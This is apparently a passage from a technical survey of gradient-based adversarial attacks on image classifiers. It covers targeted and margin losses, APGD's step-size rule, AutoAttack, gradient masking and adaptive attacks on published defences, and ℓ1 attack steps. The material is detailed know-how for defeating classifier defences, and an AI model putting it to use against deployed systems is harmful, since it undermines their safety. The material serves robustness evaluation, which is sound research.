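An untargeted margin attack can follow the wrong rival even on a linear classifier. Antoniou and colleagues give an example with two inputs and three classes:

z₁ = 0.3x₁ − 0.3x₂
z₂ = x₁ − 0.01x₂
z₃ = −0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂

In an example from Antoniou and colleagues, the input is (−0.45, −0.8) and the correct class is 1. The logits are 0.105, −0.442 and −0.488, so class 2 is the leading rival, but the boundary with class 3 is closer (0.50 away in Euclidean distance, against 0.72 for class 2). The paper gives a budget of 0.4, but no error exists within that distance, so the budget here is 0.55. The margin attack moves toward class 2 until it reaches the edge of the ball. Class 2 is still the leading rival there, so the gradient doesn't change and the attack stops moving. Cross-entropy includes both rivals and reaches class 3 after a few steps. A run aimed at class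 3 from the start reaches it in one step.

Gowal and colleagues turned this into an attack, MultiTargeted, in 2019. It divides the available steps equally among runs, each of which maximises the logit gap z_t − z_y for a different wrong class t. If all these gaps are linear inside the ball, each run can reach the maximum of its own gap. An error exists exactly when at least one of these maxima is positive, so under that condition MultiTargeted is guaranteed to find an error if there is one. The untargeted margin loss has no such guarantee, because the largest of several linear functions can have more than one peak. Real networks meet the condition only approximately, and a full set of runs needs one for each wrong class, which is 999 per image on ImageNet.

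Croce and Hein tested whether targeting strengthens APGD, their PGD variant with an automatic step size. They compared five untargeted runs with the DLR loss to nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest initial logits. The targeted attack reduced accuracy more in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On MNIST, the untargeted attack usually did better.

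The DLR formula for the targeted runs replaces the third-highest logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth. Without this change, the numerator and denominator would be equal if the target were the third-ranked class, and the loss would be stuck at −1.

### When the attacker needs a particular wrong answer

A targeted attack, which must produce one chosen class, is harder because the target's logit must exceed every other logit. The usual targeted margin loss compares it only with the highest of the others. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) describes a CIFAR-10 image on which this failed. The attack lowered the leading class's logit until a second class led, then lowered that one until the first class led again, and the target never had the highest logit. On one adversarially trained network, at some perturbation budget, the prediction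 switched to the same class at least ten times for 226 of 512 images.

Their minimal-difference loss lowers all the obstacles at once:

Σ_i max(z_i − z_t + c, 0),

where t is the target and c is a tiny positive constant that breaks ties. A class counts only while its logit is at least as high as the target's. With this loss, APGD found on average 0.5% to 12.3% more adversarial examples than with earlier losses, depending on the network and dataset. These are relative increases. If an attack succeeds on 5,000 of 10,000 images, 5% more means 250 images, or 2.5 percentage points.

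The gains apply to targeted attacks. For untargeted attacks, which succeed when any wrong class scores above the true one, Lin and colleagues went back to a form of the margin loss.

Constrained gradient descent (CGD) drops the projection. It lets the perturbation leave the ball, adds the squared overshoot to the loss with a growing weight, and uses Adam to update the pixels. In the original paper's targeted CIFAR-10 tests at 16/255, CGD beat APGD with the same minimal-difference loss in 139 of 140 sets of attempts, and it ran 11% to 19% faster than the APGD attacks.

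CGD's advantage over APGD is consistent but small. On one network, CGD succeeded on an average of 199 images that APGD missed and failed on 165 where APGD succeeded, a net gain of 34 images in 10,000. Lin and colleagues also chose some of CGD's settings separately for each defence, which APGD doesn't require, so part of the gain may come from tuning.

### How APGD sets the step size

Standard PGD uses the same step size throughout. Croce and Hein object that the best value differs between networks, that the loss soon levels off however many steps remain, and that the attack doesn't react when progress stops. APGD addresses all three and leaves the number of steps as the only setting. It works as follows:

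1. Start with a step size η of 2ε. Under ℓ∞, a sign step of this length takes every pixel to one end of its range.
2. Take an ordinary step and project it, which gives a proposal z. Then move to x + 0.75(z − x) + 0.25(x − x_prev), where x_prev is the previous point, and project again. The last term is momentum.
3. Remember the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At fixed checkpoints, decide whether to halve η. Halve it if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if η stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.
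5. After halving, return to the best point and continue from there.

With 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At the first checkpoint, APGD keeps the large step only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. If it halves η at every checkpoint, the final step size is ε/128. At a budget of 8/255, that means the step shrinks from 16 brightness levels to 1/16 of a level. This lets APGD explore the ball early and then refine the best point it has found.

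Croce and Hein separated the effect of this rule from that of the loss by running APGD and six versions of PGD with the same loss, 100 steps and five restarts. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. This is a demanding comparison because the best of the six differs from network to network.

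The size of the gain depends on which networks are included. With cross-entropy, APGD left an average of 0.84 points less accuracy across all 43 networks than PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, the most reliable of the six. With DLR, the difference was 1.94 points. These averages include defences whose gradients mislead the attack. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, the cross-entropy gain averaged 0.23 points and never exceeded 0.72. In the results of Antoniou and colleagues for 15 CIFAR-10 networks, a single APGD run also averaged 0.23 points lower than plain PGD with cross-entropy, and 0.49 points lower with DLR.

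APGD is sometimes weaker than PGD. On one defence, PGD with the extreme step size of 2ε reduced accuracy to 57.31%, while APGD reduced it only to 62.03%. Most of the cases where APGD is clearly weaker involve networks on which this step size works better than smaller ones. Croce and Hein suggest that the gradients of these networks are so unhelpful that very large steps work better, acting as a random search with a little guidance.

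Part of APGD's advantage in practice comes from returning the best point found during the run. AttackBench (Cinà et al.) records the best perturbation for every attack, which removes that part of the advantage. In its tests on the adversarially trained network, BIM came within half a point of APGD.

### Simpler changes to the step

Random step sizes can replace some of these techniques. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) multiplies each pixel's step by its own random number between 0 and 2, which keeps the average step the same. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, this lowered accuracy from 47.04% to 45.92% with 20 steps, but only from 45.29% to 45.20% with 100 steps. Ordinary 20-step PGD with ten restarts lowered it to 45.21%. On the digit network, random step sizes still lowered accuracy by a further 0.91 percentage points with 500 steps. The randomness probably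 helps PGD escape from cycles and poor peaks, which restarts and longer runs also do, but with more computation.

A badly chosen step size weakens an attack far more than these refinements strengthen it. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) re-ran a published attack that uses a printed patch to disrupt robots controlled by neural networks. With the published step size, the robots succeeded 18.5% of the time on one task and 70% on another. Raising only the step size cut these rates to 2.5% and 47.5%. The published step size was one-fifth of the value at which the attack stopped improving.

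Average loss is an unreliable guide for tuning such settings. In tests by Durgule, two adversarially trained networks had similar average losses after 20-step PGD runs (0.388 and 0.440), but their robust accuracies differed substantially at the larger of the two training budgets. An attacker who wants errors should therefore compare settings by the number of errors found.

### AutoAttack and the 2020 re-evaluation

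Croce and Hein combined two versions of APGD with two existing attacks that work differently:

- APGD with cross-entropy, one untargeted run of 100 steps.
- APGD with targeted DLR, nine runs of 100 steps, one for each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, the minimum-norm attack, also with nine targeted runs of 100 steps.
- Square Attack, the gradient-free random search, with up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The settings are the same for every network, so a defender cannot accidentally weaken the test by choosing poor ones.

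AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original evaluation for 48 of 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, its result was within 0.03 points of a PGD evaluation with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. It also found lower accuracy than reported in all nine tests of randomised defences. In those tests, APGD averaged 20 gradients at each point, and cross-entropy was the best loss, probably because it keeps lowering the true class's probability after the network first misclassifies the input. A misclassification by a small margin may disappear when the network draws new random numbers.

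The combined score doesn't show which change was responsible. Their separate results allow a rough breakdown for the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, where masked gradients are less of a concern. The averages in this table are calculated from the results for each network:

| Evaluation | Average accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Reported in the original papers | 53.84% |
| PGD with momentum, cross-entropy, five runs | 53.57% |
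| APGD, cross-entropy, one run | 53.59% |
| APGD, cross-entropy, five runs | 53.35% |
| APGD, margin loss, five runs | 53.3% |
| APGD, untargeted DLR, five runs | 53.88% |
| APGD, targeted DLR, nine runs | 51.21% |
| All of AutoAttack | 51.14% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from targeting. The step-size rule adds 0.2 points, and neither the margin loss nor untargeted DLR adds much over cross-entropy. Aiming DLR at nine classes in turn adds 2.7 points. The targeted attack also uses four more runs than the untargeted one, but going from one run to five gained only 0.24 points with cross-entropy, so the extra runs probably explain little. The other three attacks then lower the average by 0.07 points.

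The breakdown is very different for weaker defences. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD left 89.48% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0% with targeted DLR, so the choice of loss determined whether the network appeared robust. On another, targeted APGD left 32.34%, FAB found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack left 20.44%. Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on eight of the nine MNIST networks and tied with targeted APGD on the ninth. On the public MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, it left 88.56%, about two points below either version of APGD.

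Croce and Hein measured an attack's reliability by its largest shortfall from the best of the four attacks on any deterministic network. That shortfall was 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and under 12 for targeted APGD. Using a varied set of attacks therefore mainly protects against cases where one attack fails badly. It changes little on a sound network, but an evaluator cannot know in advance which networks are sound.

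*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* reports that AutoAttack often takes longer to run than the network took to train. On the 15 CIFAR-10 networks that Antoniou and colleagues attacked, robust accuracy averages 55.35% in AutoAttack's leaderboard results. Their single run of 100 steps with three losses left it at 55.76%, only 0.4 points higher, while AutoAttack allows up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries per image.

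### What the winners changed in 2021

A competition in 2021 tested how much attackers could gain when strictly limited to an average of 100 gradients and 200 predictions per image. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 1,600 teams took part. The final round used 15 adversarially trained networks that the teams had not seen, 13 for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet. The score was the average error rate, including images that the networks misclassify without any attack.

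The six best teams scored between 50.887 and 51.104, a range of 0.22 points. Their methods had much in common:

| Place | Main changes to PGD |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17 restarts of increasing length, shrinking steps, and no further effort on images with a low loss |
| 2 | Cross-entropy on logits divided by their own margin, with targeted runs for weaker networks |
| 3 | A quick attack at twice the budget, to identify images that are not worth attacking |
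| 4 | Starting points based on the network's outputs for other images, targeted runs, and momentum |
| 5 | Many short restarts, followed by a longer search from the most promising points |
| 6 | A perturbation shared between images, to fool the easiest ones, and a mixture of losses |

Most of these changes reserve computation for the images where it can make a difference. The third-placed team estimated that about 50% of images are easy to attack and about 40% are almost impossible, so the other 10% decided the contest. An attack that runs 100 steps on every image therefore wastes most of its computation.

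Nearly all the winners also used or adapted output diversified initialisation. Restarts that differ only by random pixel noise often begin with almost the same network outputs. To vary the outputs, this method starts each attack by first taking a few gradient steps that push the logits in a random direction.

The fourth-placed team reported its first-round score after each change. Plain PGD scored 46.18. Adding diversified initialisation raised the score to 51.76, targeted runs raised it to 52.09, momentum to 52.23, and the team's own starting points to 52.40. The first gain of 5.58 points is probably not due to initialisation alone. The team's attack used restarts of 20 steps, and Dong and colleagues don't give the loss or the number of restarts for plain PGD. The three later changes, which they describe more clearly, together add 0.64 points.

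### Where the leaderboard stands

AutoAttack has remained the standard test. *CARD* (2026), a paper on training small robust networks, still runs all four parts in their original configuration. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a reduced version that leaves out FAB, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and attacks only a quarter of the test images. As a result, it reports accuracies about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's. This difference is large enough to reorder closely ranked defences, but it would rarely change the conclusion about a single network.

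RobustBench ranks published defences by their lowest accuracy under any known attack. As of 2 April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 classified 73.71% of images correctly under attack and 93.68% when they were unaltered. Its training used 300 million synthetic images. The most robust CIFAR-10 network at that budget in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, with 59.53%, now ranks 36th, and the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues ranks 79th, with 44.04%.

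For most entries, AutoAttack gives the lowest known accuracy. MultiTargeted runs lowered it further for 11 networks, but only by 0.01 to 0.13 points, which suggests that generic gradient attacks can't reduce accuracy much more on these defences. Attacks designed for a particular network made a larger difference. The network with 75.28% under AutoAttack, which the first section quoted as the highest score, falls to 73.10% when the attack is adapted to its extra processing step. Another entry, built on top of an existing robust network, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attack also used perturbations computed on that original network.

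## When do all gradient attacks fail together?

FGSM, BIM, PGD, MI-FGSM and APGD all use the gradient of a loss to choose their steps. If that gradient is zero, wrong or random, all five can fail together. Researchers call it gradient masking when adversarial examples exist but the gradients are useless to an attacker.

### A loss that is flat near the image

Take an image with 3,072 pixel values and suppose that each value has one harmful direction, w_i = +1 or −1. Let s be the average of w_i·δ_i/ε. It is 0 at the original image and 1 at the most harmful corner of the ℓ∞ ball. Let the loss be

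L = 5·max(s − 0.2, 0).

At the corner the loss is 4, which with ten classes guarantees an error. But wherever s is below 0.2, the loss is zero and flat. FGSM and BIM start at s = 0 and never move, because the sign of a zero gradient is zero. Momentum doesn't help, since it only adds up zeros. PGD's random start doesn't help either, because random changes to thousands of pixels nearly cancel. The typical size of s at a random start is about 0.01, so reaching the slope would take a deviation nineteen times the usual size, which no realistic number of restarts would produce.

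A slight slope in the wrong direction would be just as bad for the attack as a flat region. The sign step ignores the gradient's size, so it would move every pixel by a full step each time until the pixel reached the wrong end of its range.

An attacker could still succeed with a single FGSM step on a second network that has the same harmful directions but no flat region. That step reaches the corner, and the resulting image also fools the first network.

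### Obfuscated gradients and how to repair them

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the way a defence is built. They describe three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, because the defence contains a step such as rounding or because its arithmetic is numerically unstable.
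- Stochastic gradients change from one calculation to the next, because the defence randomises the network or its input.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control during backpropagation through a very long computation, such as a defence that repeatedly cleans the image before classifying it.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were described as robust to white-box attacks but had no proof of robustness. Seven had obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their claimed robustness held up.

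For shattered gradients, the attacker replaces the faulty step with a smooth function, but only when calculating the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the image reaches the cat classifier from the first section. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the true gradient is zero. But rounding changes a pixel very little, so the attacker can treat it as the identity function during backpropagation. This restores the gradient (−0.57, 0.14, 0.93, −0.14). A sign step of 0.1 then gives (0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3), which rounding leaves unchanged, and the network classifies the result as "dog". The forward calculation still has to include the real rounding. In two of the defences, using the substitute in both directions made the attack far weaker or useless.

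An attacker can overcome stochastic gradients by averaging them over many random draws. The gradient of the expected loss equals the expected gradient, so the average approaches the direction the attacker needs. If a pixel's true slope is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, a single draw has the right sign 63% of the time. An average of ten draws has the right sign 85% of the time, and an average of 100 almost always does.

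If a long cleaning step makes gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can avoid differentiating through it by using a substitute gradient or by searching only among images that the step would leave unchanged.

These are some of the results at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255:

| Defence | Fault | Repair | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros | shattered | smooth substitute | 50% | 0% |
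| The same with adversarial training | shattered | smooth substitute | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | averaging | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model | vanishing | identity substitute | 46% | 9% |

The encoding in the second row made the network less robust than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy in the same study. The encoded network's training examples came from an attack that the encoding had already weakened.

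Masking can also be accidental. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes it in quantised networks, which store numbers at only a few levels to run on small devices. Gradient attacks on such a network can fail for the same reason as in the rounding example, while images computed on a full-precision version still fool it. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports a similar problem with defences that clean images using diffusion models. Earlier tests calculated the gradients through the diffusion process incorrectly, and a later tool, DiffBreak, corrects this.

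### When FGSM and PGD disagree

Adversarial training can produce masking without rounding or randomness. Training against FGSM uses one perturbed point per image, the corner ε·sign(g). Training can lower the loss there by making the whole ball safe, or by curving the loss surface so that the gradient at the original image points to a harmless corner. In the second case, FGSM fails, but PGD can still find a harmful corner because it recalculates the gradient after each short step.

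Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this failure catastrophic overfitting. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with one-step attacks at a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts:

| Attack used in training | Step size | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
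| FGSM from a random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, seven steps | not given | 82.46% | 50.69% |

This happened in the run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion described earlier, in which the gradients lost their alignment within a single epoch. Anyone who tested that network with FGSM alone would have recorded a large improvement in robustness.

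Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by exposing the network to more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion give a better explanation, which is that it makes the perturbations shorter. For a step of size α from a random point, followed by clipping, they show that the root-mean-square change per pixel is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this is about 7.1/255. The linear approximation is more accurate over that shorter distance, so the one-step attack used in training stays closer to the true worst case. With α = 16/255, the formula gives exactly 8/255, the same as for plain FGSM. The network trained with that step size also collapses in the table.

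They tested the explanation by training with plain FGSM, using a step of 7/255 and no randomness. Stopping each run before any collapse, they measured 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full step. The random start only postpones the problem, since it too ended at 0% at a budget of 10/255. A training penalty that keeps gradients aligned across the ball prevented the collapse at larger budgets, which supports the view that lost linearity causes it.

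*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same collapse with a one-step version of DeepFool, so it isn't limited to sign steps. Training with several steps reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) studied a popular method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and perturbed images. In some runs, the loss surface became jagged and ten-step PGD overestimated robustness.

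### Attacks fitted to one defence

After 2018, most researchers who proposed a defence also tried to design an attack against it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen such defences from leading conferences and broke all of them, at least in part. They needed no new techniques. What they changed was the loss, the gradient estimate or the settings, depending on the defence:

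| Defence | What the fitted attack changed | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble trained for diversity | larger and more steps, restarts, then a different kind of attack | 48.4% | 0% |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | no unstable logarithms, a margin loss, each wrong class in turn | 57% | under 5% |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | slopes averaged over a wide neighbourhood | 50.0% | 0.16% |
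| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 40 gradients averaged at each step | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | the defence's own random mixing included in every step | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | a loss aimed at one wrong class at a time | 55% | 37% |

The budget was 0.01 for the diverse ensemble and about 8/255 for the rest.

The k-winners-take-all defence masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many units at once. The loss then consists of small plateaus separated by jumps, and the gradient on one plateau gives no information about the next. At each of 100 steps, Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope from 20,000 random perturbations of about the size of the budget, or two million evaluations per image in total. Averaging over such a wide area smooths out the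 plateaus and leaves a usable direction.

Shared poor settings, as well as a poor gradient, can make similar attacks fail together. The diverse ensemble's gradients had no obvious problem, but its original evaluation used BIM, PGD and the momentum attack, each with ten steps of ε/10, and all three stopped too early. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 lowered it to 20%, using 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%. For the remaining images, Tramèr and colleagues used an attack that starts from a distant misclassified image and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. A few repetitions of this attack reduced accuracy to zero.

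In another case the fault was in the code, which tested a detector of adversarial examples with a version of PGD that left out the sign function. At a budget of 0.1, this version succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% of the time with the margin loss. The gap reflects how small raw cross-entropy gradients can be.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they attacked, but they chose the defences as examples of different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often defences fail in general. They did choose them before attacking and reported every result, so they did not pick only the ones that broke. They conclude that nobody can automate this kind of attack. That is convincing for detectors and for defences with several interacting parts, where the attacker has to work out what to maximise, but less so for the diverse ensemble, where a standard attack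 with enough steps was mostly sufficient.

The same problem occurs in privacy research. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that reconstruct training images from a classifier. These attacks recovered substantially more after simple changes fitted to each defence. This suggests that the defences had altered the gradients so that one optimiser could not find the useful directions, although those directions still existed.

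### Checks for masked gradients

Most checks compare two attackers, one stronger than the other. The stronger attacker should do at least as well on every image. If it doesn't, its attack is flawed, and the network's measured robustness is too high.

| Check | Warning sign | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | accuracy falls further | gradients that stay flat or wrong however long the attack runs |
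| Enlarge the budget | accuracy stops falling, or stays above chance when any image can be turned grey | masking that weakens the attack only at small budgets |
| Run a gradient-free attack | it finds errors that the gradient attack missed | randomised defences, which also confuse many gradient-free attacks |
| Transfer examples from another network | they fool the network more often than its own gradients do | weaknesses that the source network doesn't share |

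In the flat-loss example, doubling the number of steps doesn't change the result, which would wrongly suggest that the attack had converged. A gradient-free attack that estimates slopes from nearby outputs finds the same flat region. Moderately increasing the perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate either, which is a warning that the attack may be failing. An adversarial example transferred from another model reveals the error directly by fooling the network.

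The budget check can use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 as a fixed reference point, because an attacker can then turn every image into the same grey square and no classifier can truly beat chance. The ensemble with error-correcting codes still scored nearly 40% at that budget, which proved that the attack had failed. Its designers had instead taken the drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against masking.

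Carlini and colleagues recommend transferring attacks from a network as similar as possible to the defended one. Thermometer encoding failed this check before anyone repaired its gradients, because transferred examples reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. A failed transfer is much weaker evidence, because even good transfer attacks often succeed less than half the time. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image, and warn that their whole list of checks is neither necessary nor sufficient.

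Recent papers use these checks unevenly. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) raised the number of attack steps from 10 to 500 and found that two earlier defences, MART and UIAT, lost accuracy sharply, while its own method lost less. This tests convergence well, but all 500 steps depend on the same gradient.

*DRIFT* (2025) instead compared calculated gradients with slopes measured from small changes to the image, and found close agreement. This rules out incorrect gradients, but correct gradients could still mislead an attack. The largest change tested had a Euclidean length of 0.01. On a standard 224-by-224 colour image, a corner of the ℓ∞ ball with a budget of 4/255 is about 6 from the original image, 600 times as far.

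Gradient-free checks can fail too. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defence that shifts the direction score-based query attacks estimate from the network's outputs. The shift is deterministic, so averaging more queries doesn't remove it. If a gradient attack and a query attack both fail on a network with this defence, they may have failed for related reasons.

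### Does reinforcement learning make a classifier robust?

In June 2026, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, reported that a different way of training makes PGD much less effective. Their network picks a class at random according to its predicted probabilities and receives a reward if the choice is right. Half the time it picks uniformly instead, to encourage exploration. These are their results for a six-layer CIFAR-10 network:

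| Test | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 90.74% | 88.50% |
| ℓ2 PGD, budget 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| ℓ2 PGD examples computed on the ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% |
| ℓ∞ PGD, budget 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| AutoAttack, lowest reported figure | 11.60% | 11.96% |

In the same set of tests, PGD using this network's own gradients reduced its accuracy to 48.84%, while adversarial examples transferred from the ordinary network reduced it to 8.29%. So for at least 40% of the test images, white-box PGD failed even though an adversarial example existed. Zou and colleagues likewise conclude that reinforcement learning makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them.

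The budget check also suggests that the attack was weak. Accuracy under PGD fell only from 71.17% to 69.05% when the ℓ2 budget rose from 0.5 to 2.0, although the attacker could move four times as far. A budget of 7.0 is very large for these images, equivalent to changing every colour value by 32 of 255 brightness levels. Yet an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 also kept 46.08% accuracy at that budget. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, but a weak attack seems much more likely.

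The AutoAttack result is harder to interpret because Zou and colleagues give its budget as 7.0 without naming the norm. The scores resemble those from their ℓ∞ tests near 8/255. If AutoAttack did use ℓ∞, the fall from 56% to 12% reflects a change of norm as well as a better attack.

The proposed explanation is only partly persuasive. It relies on smaller gradients and less stable gradient directions, but the ℓ2 attack rescales every gradient to the same length, so size alone shouldn't matter. The unstable directions could matter, because successive gradients had a cosine of about 0.8 on the ordinary network and about −0.2 on the other, which suggests that the attack on the second network kept overshooting and turning back. Repeating the attack with smaller steps would have been an obvious way to test this.

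Zou and colleagues make a stronger claim for reinforcement learning combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way had 32.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 19.55% for ordinary adversarial training. Its accuracy under PGD is still inflated, since it was 46.91% when the attack used the network's own gradients but only 22.56% on transferred examples. But gradient masking alone can't easily explain the higher accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search.

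Part of the advantage may be real, but reinforcement learning is not necessarily the cause. The reinforcement-learning networks trained for 2,000 epochs and the others for 100. Both adversarially trained networks also learned from FGSM examples with a budget of only 3/255, which makes for a weak baseline. The advantage shrank to 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 and to 0.9 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Zou and colleagues leave testing an attack fitted to the combined defence to future work.

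## What changes when the budget is measured in another norm?

Most of the evidence that gradient attacks give similar results comes from ℓ∞ tests, much of it from CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Under another norm, the attacks search a set of a different shape and need different steps, and their results differ more.

### How the budgets compare

If an attacker changes each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of (8/255)·√3072 = 1.74 and an ℓ1 size of (8/255)·3072 = 96.4. The customary budgets in those norms are far smaller, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The corners of the ℓ∞ ball, where sign attacks tend to finish, are therefore well outside the other two balls. But the ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets allow much larger changes to a few values, as this table shows in units of 1/255:

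| Budget | Largest change to one value | Largest equal change to all values | Values that can change by 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8 | 8 | 3,072 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 127.5 | 2.3 | 254 |
| ℓ1, 12 | 255 | 1.0 | 382 |

None of the three balls contains another, so robustness in one doesn't guarantee robustness in another. The perturbations also look different. An ℓ∞ perturbation is a faint texture over the whole picture. An ℓ2 perturbation is strongest where the gradient is large. An ℓ1 or ℓ0 perturbation leaves most of the picture untouched but can turn a few pixels from black to a bright colour. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) point out that people may notice such large changes, and they propose extra limits on where pixels can change and by how much.

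### Why ℓ1 attacks need their own steps

As derived earlier, the steepest ascent step under ℓ1 puts the whole budget on the value with the largest gradient. In an image, that value may be so close to 0 or 1 that it can barely move. For the cat picture (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4) with a gradient of (4, −2, 1, −1) and an ℓ1 budget of 1, the first pixel can rise by only 0.1, so putting the whole budget on it and clipping gains 0.4. The best allowed perturbation raises the first pixel by 0.1, lowers the second by 0.5 and uses the remaining 0.4 to raise the third, for a gain of 1.8.

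Croce and Hein (2021) prove in *Mind the Box* that this is the general rule. The attacker goes through the values in order of gradient size and moves each as far as its range allows, until the budget runs out. If brightness is evenly distributed between 0 and 1, a value can change by one half on average, so a budget of 12 covers about 24 values. That is under 1% of a CIFAR-10 picture, and an attack that changes so few values per step makes slow progress in 100 steps. An earlier ℓ1 version of PGD called SLIDE therefore moves a fixed share of the values at each step, by default the 1% with the largest gradients. The best share depends on the network.

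A second problem is that clipping the pixels after projecting onto an ℓ1 ball can leave much of the budget unused. The projection shrinks every change by the same amount, stopping at zero, until their sizes add up to ε. Suppose two pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.5, the budget is 0.5, and a step would raise them by 0.8 and 0.6. Projecting onto the ball subtracts 0.45 from each change, which leaves 0.35 and 0.15, and clipping then cuts the first to 0.1. The result uses only half the budget. The exact projection onto the set of allowed images gives changes of 0.1 and 0.4, which use all of it.

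As the second section showed, the same shortcut is exact under ℓ∞ but not in general under ℓ2. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves this for either order of the two operations. The error matters most under ℓ1 because a budget of 12 is large compared with the range of a single pixel. Croce and Hein show that the shortcut never uses more of the ℓ1 budget than the exact projection and often uses less, so the attack cannot reach some of the allowed perturbations. The exact projection takes about as long to compute, and it strengthened almost every ℓ1 attack they tried it in.

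ℓ1-APGD combines the exact projection with steps that become sparser during the run. Each step moves the k values with the largest gradients by equal amounts. At first k is a fifth of all the values, or 614 on CIFAR-10. After every 4% of the run, the attack resets k to two-thirds of the number of values changed in its best perturbation so far. The step size starts at ε. If k has fallen by more than 5% at a reset, the step size returns to ε; otherwise it shrinks by a third, to a minimum of ε/10. Early steps therefore explore widely, and late steps typically change about 2ε values, close to the number the theory suggests.

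The best points of an ℓ1 ball tend to lie on its sharp edges, and a search inside the ball takes a long time to find them. The stronger version of ℓ1-APGD therefore runs the first 30% of its steps in a ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% in one of radius 2ε, and the rest within the actual budget of ε.

Croce and Hein compared six ℓ1 attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 12. Each had 100 steps, except that EAD, which adds an ℓ1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner attack, had nine times as many. ALMA is another penalty method, and B&B starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original. These are the accuracies they left on three networks:

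| Attack | Network trained under ℓ1 | Network trained under ℓ2 | Network trained under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-APGD | 61.3% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| B&B | 62.4% | 36.8% | 18.7% |
| EAD | 64.6% | 40.3% | 25.1% |
| ALMA | 65.0% | 46.4% | 18.4% |
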